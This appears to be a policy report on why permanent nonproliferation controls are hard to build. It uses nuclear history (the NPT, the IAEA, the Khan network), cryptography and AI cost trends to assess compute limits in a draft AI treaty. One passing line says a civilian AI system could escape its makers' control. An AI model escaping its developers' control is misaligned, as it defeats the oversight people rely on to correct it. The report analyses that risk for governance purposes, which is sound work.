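# Why Permanent Nonproliferation Controls Are Hard to Design

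## Temporary and permanent controls, and how the nuclear regime works

Nonproliferation means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to actors that do not yet have it. These are usually states, but can also be companies or terrorist groups. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case, and governments have tried both temporary and permanent controls on them.

A temporary control, such as the secrecy around the first American atomic bombs, delays others until they develop the technology on their own. In 1949 a US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one within months, as Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, recounts in the magazine Asterisk.

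Governments intend a permanent control to hold indefinitely, even against actors that can build the technology themselves. The standard example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and by Robichaud's count, two dozen keep some ability to make them in reserve.

A government can run a temporary control largely at home by classifying research, guarding its laboratories and refusing export licences. A permanent control is a much bigger undertaking because it has to apply inside other countries' laboratories.

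### Choussat's argument for enforcement

Felix Choussat, who writes on AI and national security, worked through the consequences in a November 2025 essay. The essay is about AI, but most of its reasoning applies to any technology that more than one actor can discover.

Whoever has a technology first can refuse to sell it, lock up the designs and stop publishing research. These measures slow its spread, but rivals can still build their own. In Choussat's example, American limits on chip sales to China make a difference only until China sets up its own supply chain for AI hardware. A training method that a company keeps secret stays exclusive only until researchers elsewhere find an equivalent, and falling costs let more of them try. Choussat makes the same point about the nuclear bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard may have been the first to think of a nuclear chain reaction, but the idea was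 obvious enough that somebody else would have had it.

Once others can build the technology, withholding it no longer stops it from spreading. Anyone who still wants to stop the spread has to act on the other actors directly, which Choussat calls active enforcement. This requires a control that is large in scope, ways to intervene when an actor does not cooperate, and incentives for powerful actors to go along. Choussat states these requirements only briefly, so the reasons that follow are this report's own. A control that leaves out a capable state leaves that state free to build the technology, and perhaps to sell it. Without a means of intervention, the control restrains only actors who would have complied anyway. Powerful actors need incentives because they would have to do most of the intervening, and hardly anyone can intervene against them.

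Choussat also wants enforcement to do as little damage as possible to privacy and to the technology's useful applications. For AI, Choussat leans towards a joint American and Chinese effort to keep superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) from everyone else, and sees little chance for a unilateral American promise not to build it.

Choussat cites the NPT as a precedent and claims that it works only because its members are willing and able to bomb the enrichment plants of states that refuse to obey the rules. (Enrichment plants concentrate the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.) We can test this claim against history. It would look weak if most states had given up the bomb without anyone threatening them, if the bombing had come mainly from states outside the treaty, or if the bombing had failed to stop the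 programmes it hit.

The general argument could hold without that claim. Even if bombing turned out to matter little, withholding would still fail against a state able to build for itself, but the list of things that can restrain such a state would change. Choussat's list consists mostly of coercive measures. A government may also decide that it is better off without the weapon, and the nuclear regime relies a good deal on such decisions.

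### What the treaty obliges states to do

Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) lists five such states: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, which first tested a device in 1974, would have to give up its arsenal to join.

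Five of the eleven articles in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, contain the main promises. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help or encourage any non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

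Article III of the treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to sign an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, and to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to do this. However, all members may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material comes under safeguards.

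In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got Articles IV and VI. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. It is also a weakness, because peaceful use may include enrichment. As Robichaud points out, a state can therefore honour its obligations and still come very close to having a weapon.

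Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline. In January 2026, nuclear-armed states inside and outside the treaty had about 12,187 warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number in military stockpiles for potential use had grown by roughly 130 in a year.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the leading example of a permanent control, but Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The same article required a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

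Membership is nearly universal, with 191 states by Robichaud's count. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, have never joined. They are holdouts, meaning actors that never join a control, rather than members that break its rules. Israel's absence is relevant to Choussat's claim because Israel was outside the treaty when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

North Korea's membership status is less clear. It was a member and announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003, but the treaty's members had issued no statement on that withdrawal as of 2011, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). Iran is still a member, but its MPs debated leaving in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Exit bills are already before parliament, which would pass them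 quickly if the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*.

### How a case reaches the Security Council

The NPT does not specify what should happen to a state that violates it, and its preamble recalls the UN Charter's rule against the threat or use of force. What enforcement the regime has comes through a separate document, the IAEA Statute, and through the UN Security Council.

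IAEA inspectors monitor nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, and the plants that make, process or use it. A state declares what it has, and inspectors check the accounts against what they find. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, stresses that the duty extends to undeclared material, since otherwise a government could escape the rules by hiding material. Because inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, the standard agreement allows the IAEA's governing board to report a state when the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. About 140 states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA introduced it after discovering, in the 1990s, that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium.

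The Statute requires inspectors who find non-compliance to report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the offending state to correct the violation and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can cut off nuclear assistance, ask for materials and equipment back, and suspend a persistent offender's membership rights.

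Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the Statute uses "shall" at each step, which makes the sequence automatic on paper. But the Board is a political body, and, as the Arms Control Association has also noted, the Statute does not define non-compliance or give criteria for finding it. By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states, which Carlson lists with the years of the findings: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011).

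Iran's second referral illustrates how much discretion the procedure leaves. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites, and the next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. Reporting the breach to the Security Council required another resolution, which the Board did not pass until 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Twenty-three states voted for it, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained.

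The Council can impose sanctions or freeze assets, as AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* explains, but Russia and China have vetoes and are unlikely to allow it. After the 2006 referral, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran refused. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) compares that response with the present deadlock. The procedure was the same both times, but the veto-holders' positions had changed. The five states with vetoes are also the five that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

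### McNamara's forecast and the nine

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, gave President Kennedy a secret study of how far the bomb might spread. Four countries had the bomb then. McNamara expected that eight more might acquire it by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many others could follow soon after, because the cost of nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five. A month later Kennedy warned at a press conference that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s.

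More than sixty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, lists the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Of McNamara's eight, China, India and Israel have the bomb today, South Africa built six warheads and later dismantled them, and Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any. Pakistan and North Korea were not among the eight.

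McNamara wrote of what might happen, so the study was more a list of candidates than a prediction. Still, Robichaud cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964 in which an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable. Robichaud thinks the forecasters went wrong by assuming that the barriers were technological when they were really political. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country able to build the bomb had done so, but within a couple of decades many capable countries had chosen not to.

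Robichaud argues that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of acquiring nuclear weapons and decided against it. American and Soviet protection gave allies less reason to acquire them, while export controls, sanctions and the threat of military force made acquiring them harder or riskier. A growing norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered more than any of these. If this account is right, force was one pressure among several, and Choussat's "only" is too strong.

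The comparison with McNamara's forecast shows that something held down the number of nuclear-armed states, but not how much the treaty contributed, because several restraints were at work in the same decades. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, since France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out in its early years.

### Why people apply the nuclear model to AI

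*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. The analogy is attractive because both technologies have civilian and military uses and could harm whole societies, and because the rivalry between the United States and China recalls the Cold War. The nuclear regime also offers institutions to copy. In May 2023, OpenAI's founders wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need something like an IAEA eventually. AI also seems to have a physical bottleneck similar to the nuclear one. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the most capable AI models need large clusters of specialised chips, which outsiders can locate and observe.

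Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the comparison fails, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The comparison might fail because AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. IAEA inspectors know which materials and plants to watch, but Robichaud saw no consensus on which AI activities are unsafe. Separating military from peaceful uses would not solve the problem, since a civilian system could also escape its makers' control.

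## Why withholding a technology only delays its spread

A withheld technology can spread when other people build their own version or copy the owner's. The Soviet Union did both to make its first atomic bomb. Its physicists could probably have designed one unaided, but the device they tested in 1949 closely followed an American design that spies had passed to them.

A technology usually gets cheaper to build over time, so one that only a superpower could once afford may later be affordable to almost anyone, even if no secrets leak. Whether others can copy it depends on how well its owner guards it, and a single lapse can be enough to let them. For AI, researchers have measured how quickly the cost of building falls.

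### The falling cost of building

Suppose a company spends C0 dollars to train the first AI model with some dangerous ability. If the cost of training an equally capable model then falls by a factor of r every year, the cost after t years is:

C(t) = C0 / r^t

Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the cost of repeating its result falls by a factor of r = 3 each year. Repeating it costs about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and $1.2 million after four. By then, a great many organisations can afford to repeat a result that few could have afforded at first.

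The value r = 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it was trained on, and it allows the same size and data to produce a lower error each year as algorithms improve. In the paper's preferred fit, the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3.

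This figure covers only better algorithms. Chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). With both effects, the $100 million run would cost about $430,000 after four years. At least one recorded price has fallen at a similar pace. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That is a fall of nearly a factor of four a year.

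Several later estimates of the algorithmic part are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models from many different tests on one scale, has a central estimate of 6× per year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a halt to advanced AI development, looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a median of 16× across those levels and a weighted average of 60×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess was 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×.

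| Estimate | What it covers | r per year | Time for $100 million to fall to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Main training stage, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability across many benchmarks | about 6 | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | about 10 | 2 years |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 1.7 to 1.1 years |

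Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 study left out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, and post-training has become much more important since then. The newer figures are also based on only a few models. Ho says "the evidence looks pretty shoddy", and one of Ho's papers assumed that every company has equally good software, which Ho now calls clearly false.

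*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), the newest paper on the subject, still puts the rate near 3, but it pools older measurements. These include the 2024 study and *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found a rate of about 3 for the cost of running models rather than training them. So 3 is a cautious value, and Ho's 10 is probably a better guess for the past few years.

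A small actor may not get the full benefit of either rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the gain in algorithmic efficiency came from innovations that save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Companies also keep some of their methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a newcomer without the best methods starts far behind.

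### Why the leader gets a head start

Better algorithms also help the leading companies. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, which lowers the price of a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which raises the performance a given budget can buy. If a new method cuts the compute for a task to a tenth, a smaller laboratory can afford a model that was out of reach, and the leading company can train a better model for the same money. New dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend the most.

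The head start lasts from when a capability first appears until many others can afford it. Under the cost model, if the leader spends k times as much as a follower can, the follower has to wait roughly ln k / ln r years. For a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget, this is 4.2 years at r = 3 but only two years at r = 10. The leader may stay ahead indefinitely by finding new capabilities, but it eventually loses its monopoly on each one.

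Pilz and colleagues add an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which software has done almost perfectly since the early 2000s. Once the leader is near the ceiling, better algorithms mostly help everyone else.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever systems are most advanced at the moment, which are few, expensive and hard to hide. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Only a leading company can reach that level at first, but more people can every year. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist who can make smallpox does not care whether a better model exists.

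Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon, and the level of enrichment, kept falling. Inspectors could at first watch large stocks of uranium and the big enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective at the same time. A legal limit on training compute faces the same problem if nobody lowers it.

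Toner thinks AI has become easier to access over time, unlike nuclear technology. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner would therefore use the time before a technology spreads to prepare defences instead of trying to stop the spread permanently.

### How the US government lost control of cryptography

Until the 1970s, serious work on codes required scarce mathematicians and expensive machines, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, dominated the field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical encryption system based on similar ideas.

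Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret. Clifford Cocks worked out the equivalent of RSA there in 1973. Nobody leaked it, but secrecy delayed its spread by only four years, because three academics then discovered the same method independently.

The US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption by classing it as a munition, which meant that exporting it required a licence. The NSA also asked researchers to submit papers for voluntary review before publication. In the 1990s American companies could easily export only software with short keys, and in 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days using idle computers.

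By 1991 ordinary computers were fast enough to run strong encryption. That year Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years over unlicensed export, then dropped the case. The US government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave officials a way to obtain the key. Hardly anyone bought it. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption. Later that year it chose a design by two Belgians as the new encryption standard for its own use.

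The spread of encryption fits the cost model well. Rediscovery ended the secrecy, cheap computers removed the hardware barrier, and copying then spread the technology. The case is a weaker guide to how hard a government would fight to control a weapon. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and banks and online shops needed it, so officials had strong reasons to give way. They would have had less reason to do so with an offence-dominant technology, one that makes attacking cheaper or easier than defending, though computers would still have become cheaper.

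### The gas centrifuge and the Khan network

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because a bomb takes scarce material as well as knowledge. In the 1940s, enriching uranium required huge industrial plants. One method, gaseous diffusion, forces uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and the American plant that used it at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered more than 40 acres. Few countries could have afforded such a plant, and it would have been hard to hide.

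The gas centrifuge uses a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs and fits in an ordinary industrial building. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, helped to develop a simple version while he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union. After returning to the West in 1956, he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia and described it in an unclassified report. In 1960 the United States pressed its allies to keep further centrifuge work secret.

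Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got around the secrecy over uranium enrichment by copying centrifuge designs. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up, and in 1975 he took the designs and the names of suppliers home to Pakistan. Exporting countries were tightening their rules after India's 1974 nuclear test, but Pakistan bought the parts it needed separately, and often no control list covered them. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998. From the late 1980s, Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

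In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that a country does not need a supplier like A. Q. Khan to get centrifuges. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries can probably build simple centrifuges good enough for a weapons programme. If so, something other than export controls must be keeping most of them from building the bomb. Kemp recommends paying more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

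Libya's experience counts against the claim that centrifuges are easy. Libya bought designs and thousands of components from Khan's network, yet it had enriched no uranium by the time it gave up its programme in December 2003. Buying designs and parts evidently does not give a country the skill to make and run the machines. Imports also saved Pakistan and Iran years of work, so blocking them earlier would have delayed both programmes.

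Even so, far more states could build a bomb than have built one. Of Khan's three foreign customers, only North Korea has built bombs, and its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, which centrifuges do not produce. Technical barriers alone do not explain this gap, which supports Robichaud's view that the main barriers were political.

That explanation is less reassuring for AI. Fewer than two hundred governments decide whether to seek nuclear weapons, and other states can bargain with each of them. If a dangerous AI capability costs $1 million to reproduce, far more people can decide to reproduce it, and some of them will have nothing to lose.

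### What slows the spread of AI now

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The controls try to make computing power scarce and do not restrict algorithms. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from assembling eight chips in a basement, but more realistic as a limit on who can build a frontier cluster, which may contain hundreds of thousands of chips.

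Chinese developers are short of computing power. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American companies also have more money, so chip controls explain only part of that gap. Smuggling weakens the controls, and Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* (2026) that smuggled chips may leave no formal records for governments to trace.

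A follower can make up for some missing hardware by distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The follower needs the stronger model's answers but not its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In an early demonstration that Epoch AI describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% as much computing power to train. That saving equals roughly three years of progress at r = 3.

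Observers disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies, and the test case is Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says that distillation helped to a relatively small degree at most. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that distillation clearly helped but was far from the only factor, and attributes much of the result to the model's unusual size. On either view, cutting off distillation would lengthen the delay but would not make it long again.

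Stealing a model's weights removes the delay altogether. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it, as Barnett points out, so a thief avoids the cost of training. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy. After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan within about a week.

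Developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The lag between these models and the best closed ones is the most direct measure of how long a capability stays exclusive. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months for early 2026.

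The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where the danger is more immediate. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Earlier that year, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In June, the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI-driven attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that their cyber agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users.

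These lags are much shorter than the cost model predicts. Under the model, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget should need about two years to catch up at r = 3, and one year at r = 10. Some of the difference may arise because a company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. The rest suggests that r is higher than the older estimates, or that copying accounts for much of the followers' progress.

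The true delay is probably somewhat longer than the measured one. Companies may reach a score privately before they release anything, as Raschka notes, and Mowshowitz suspects that Kimi K3 does better on tests than in practical use. Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs 64 or more AI chips to serve, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 40, which is 23 points below the top. A small group without a data centre must wait longer than three months, though the falling cost of computing shortens that wait.

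The United States could not lengthen the overall lag between closed and open-weight models much by acting alone. The leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison is Chinese and was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Washington had banned American companies from publishing weights, the measured lag would still have been 93 days.

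## How much a permanent control has to cover

An American ban on publishing model weights would fail because its scope is too narrow. A control's scope is the actors, materials, activities and knowledge it covers. A narrow scope is cheaper and less intrusive, but a permanent control must have very few gaps.

### Why one uncovered actor can be enough

Suppose n actors are free to pursue a forbidden technology, and each has a probability p of succeeding in a given year. If their chances are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

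P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If twenty actors each have a 2% chance of success per year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33% a year, and 98% over ten years. A control that completely stopped nineteen of them would cut the yearly risk to 2%, but the remaining actor would still have a 64% chance of success over fifty years. That gap is acceptable in a temporary control but not in a permanent one, unless something else keeps lowering the remaining actor's yearly chance.

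Real actors are not equally capable. Suppose one of the twenty is a major power with a 30% chance a year, and the other nineteen still have 2% each. Together the nineteen have a 32% chance, so covering only the major power would leave about as much risk as covering only the other nineteen.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the actors' chances are independent. If the same unsolved scientific problem holds all twenty actors back, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the yearly chance that at least one succeeds could be as low as 2%. If no two succeeded in the same year, the chance could be as high as 40%. One success can also change the odds for others. India's 1974 test gave Pakistan a stronger reason to build a bomb, and Khan later sold Pakistan's centrifuge technology to three more countries. A control can raise the chances of the actors it doesn't cover.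 Barnett warns that AI researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate with tracking.

How much a single gap in a control matters depends on how much damage one actor could do by getting through it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that the world cannot risk even one failure with superintelligence, and compare the danger of one built outside a treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. They estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

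### How suppliers and the Security Council widened the nuclear regime

The NPT left gaps in who and what it covered, and governments have spent half a century filling them. Article III requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing nuclear material, but does not list the equipment. Fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on a definition, and the Swiss professor Claude Zangger chaired the meetings (Zangger Committee, 2026). They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the requirement for safeguards.

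The list came too late to affect India, which was outside the treaty. In May 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. The main exporters responded in 1975 by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members included France, which did not join the NPT until 1992. The group's rules also cover transfers of technology. After inspectors found that Iraq had bought goods with ordinary industrial uses for its secret weapons programme, the group added a second list in 1992 to cover such dual-use goods. The group now has 48 member governments and the Zangger Committee has 39, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Promoting Responsible Nuclear Supplier Behaviour* (2026).

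Khan's network exposed another gap by showing that private dealers can trade across borders without any government ordering it. In April 2004, six months after the seizure of the ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbids all states to support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw such activity, secure and account for sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds every UN member, including those that never signed the NPT. It is still the only universal and legally binding instrument on the subject, as the British diplomat MacNaughtan noted in *Resolution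 1540 remains as important to international security today*.

The resolution's wide scope does not guarantee much in practice, since each state writes and enforces its own laws under it. The Security Council committee that oversees the resolution has also had trouble functioning. At a Council meeting in August 2025, delegates called for an end to a political deadlock that had left the committee without a work programme and with expert posts vacant, according to the United Nations. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) noted that the committee still had no chair in mid-March 2026. Some Council members saw persistent challenges later in the year, according to UNODA (2026), and a comprehensive review is due in 2027.

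The Nuclear Suppliers Group, its dual-use list and Resolution 1540 each came after someone had exploited the gap it was meant to close. Governments could tolerate learning this way because each failure meant, at worst, one more nuclear-armed state. If even one failure with a technology were intolerable, a control on it would need the right scope from the start.

### What the three nuclear holdouts have meant

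India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building nuclear weapons. In 2009 the Security Council's Resolution 1887 called on all states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states and to follow its terms in the meantime, but none of the three has joined. India and Pakistan were testing missiles in spring 2026, according to *Nuclear Tracker* (2026), published by CAPSS, an Indian defence think tank. On 9 May India tested a version of its long-range Agni V missile that carries several warheads, each able to strike a separate target.

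In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its guidelines so that India could buy civil nuclear technology and fuel. In 2009 India signed an IAEA safeguards agreement covering its civil programme, according to the study site BharatNotes, and in 2016 it applied to join the group. The exemption brought more of India's nuclear industry under inspection, but it also gave India, which has never joined the treaty, much of what the treaty offers its members in return for giving up the bomb.

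A control can cover an actor that isn't a formal member. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Scher and colleagues would copy this arrangement for AI, because Taiwan's status is disputed and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips.

The nuclear nonproliferation regime has survived its holdouts, but the damage they have done goes beyond adding three arsenals. Khan's network grew out of Pakistan's programme, and the network's three foreign customers were all parties to the treaty when they began to buy. An actor outside a control can therefore weaken it among the actors it covers.

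### The limits in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty at MIRI that gives exact figures for an AI control. The United States and China would lead a coalition, open to all states, to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. The treaty's main limits are on training compute, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it.

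| What the draft limits | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model: banned above | 10^24 FLOP | Slightly below models near the frontier in August 2025, leaving a margin for better algorithms |
| Further training of an existing model: banned above | 10^23 FLOP | Nobody can recall published weights, but governments can stop large changes to them |
| Any training: needs inspectors' approval above | 10^22 FLOP | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists would not cross the line by accident |
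| Chips allowed outside monitored sites | 16 H100-equivalents | Too slow to complete a banned run in a practical time |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number sixteen was chosen to fit the training limits. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the ban at 10^24. A group could not get around the rule simply by splitting its chips between buildings, because the draft also counts chips that have fast links or work together on one task.

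Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster of more than sixteen chips under monitoring at a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into one. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily, and those with 10,000 probably without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The sixteen-chip limit is therefore well below the size they are confident inspectors can find.

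The training limits also go out of date as algorithms improve. At the older estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 could match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft treats as near the frontier of its time, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At Ho's more recent best guess of tenfold a year, the equivalent is 10^25 FLOP. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it.

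### Why the draft restricts research

Lowering the thresholds cannot go on for ever. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, and sixteen chips is the right limit today, the right limit after t years is:

N(t) = 16 / r^t

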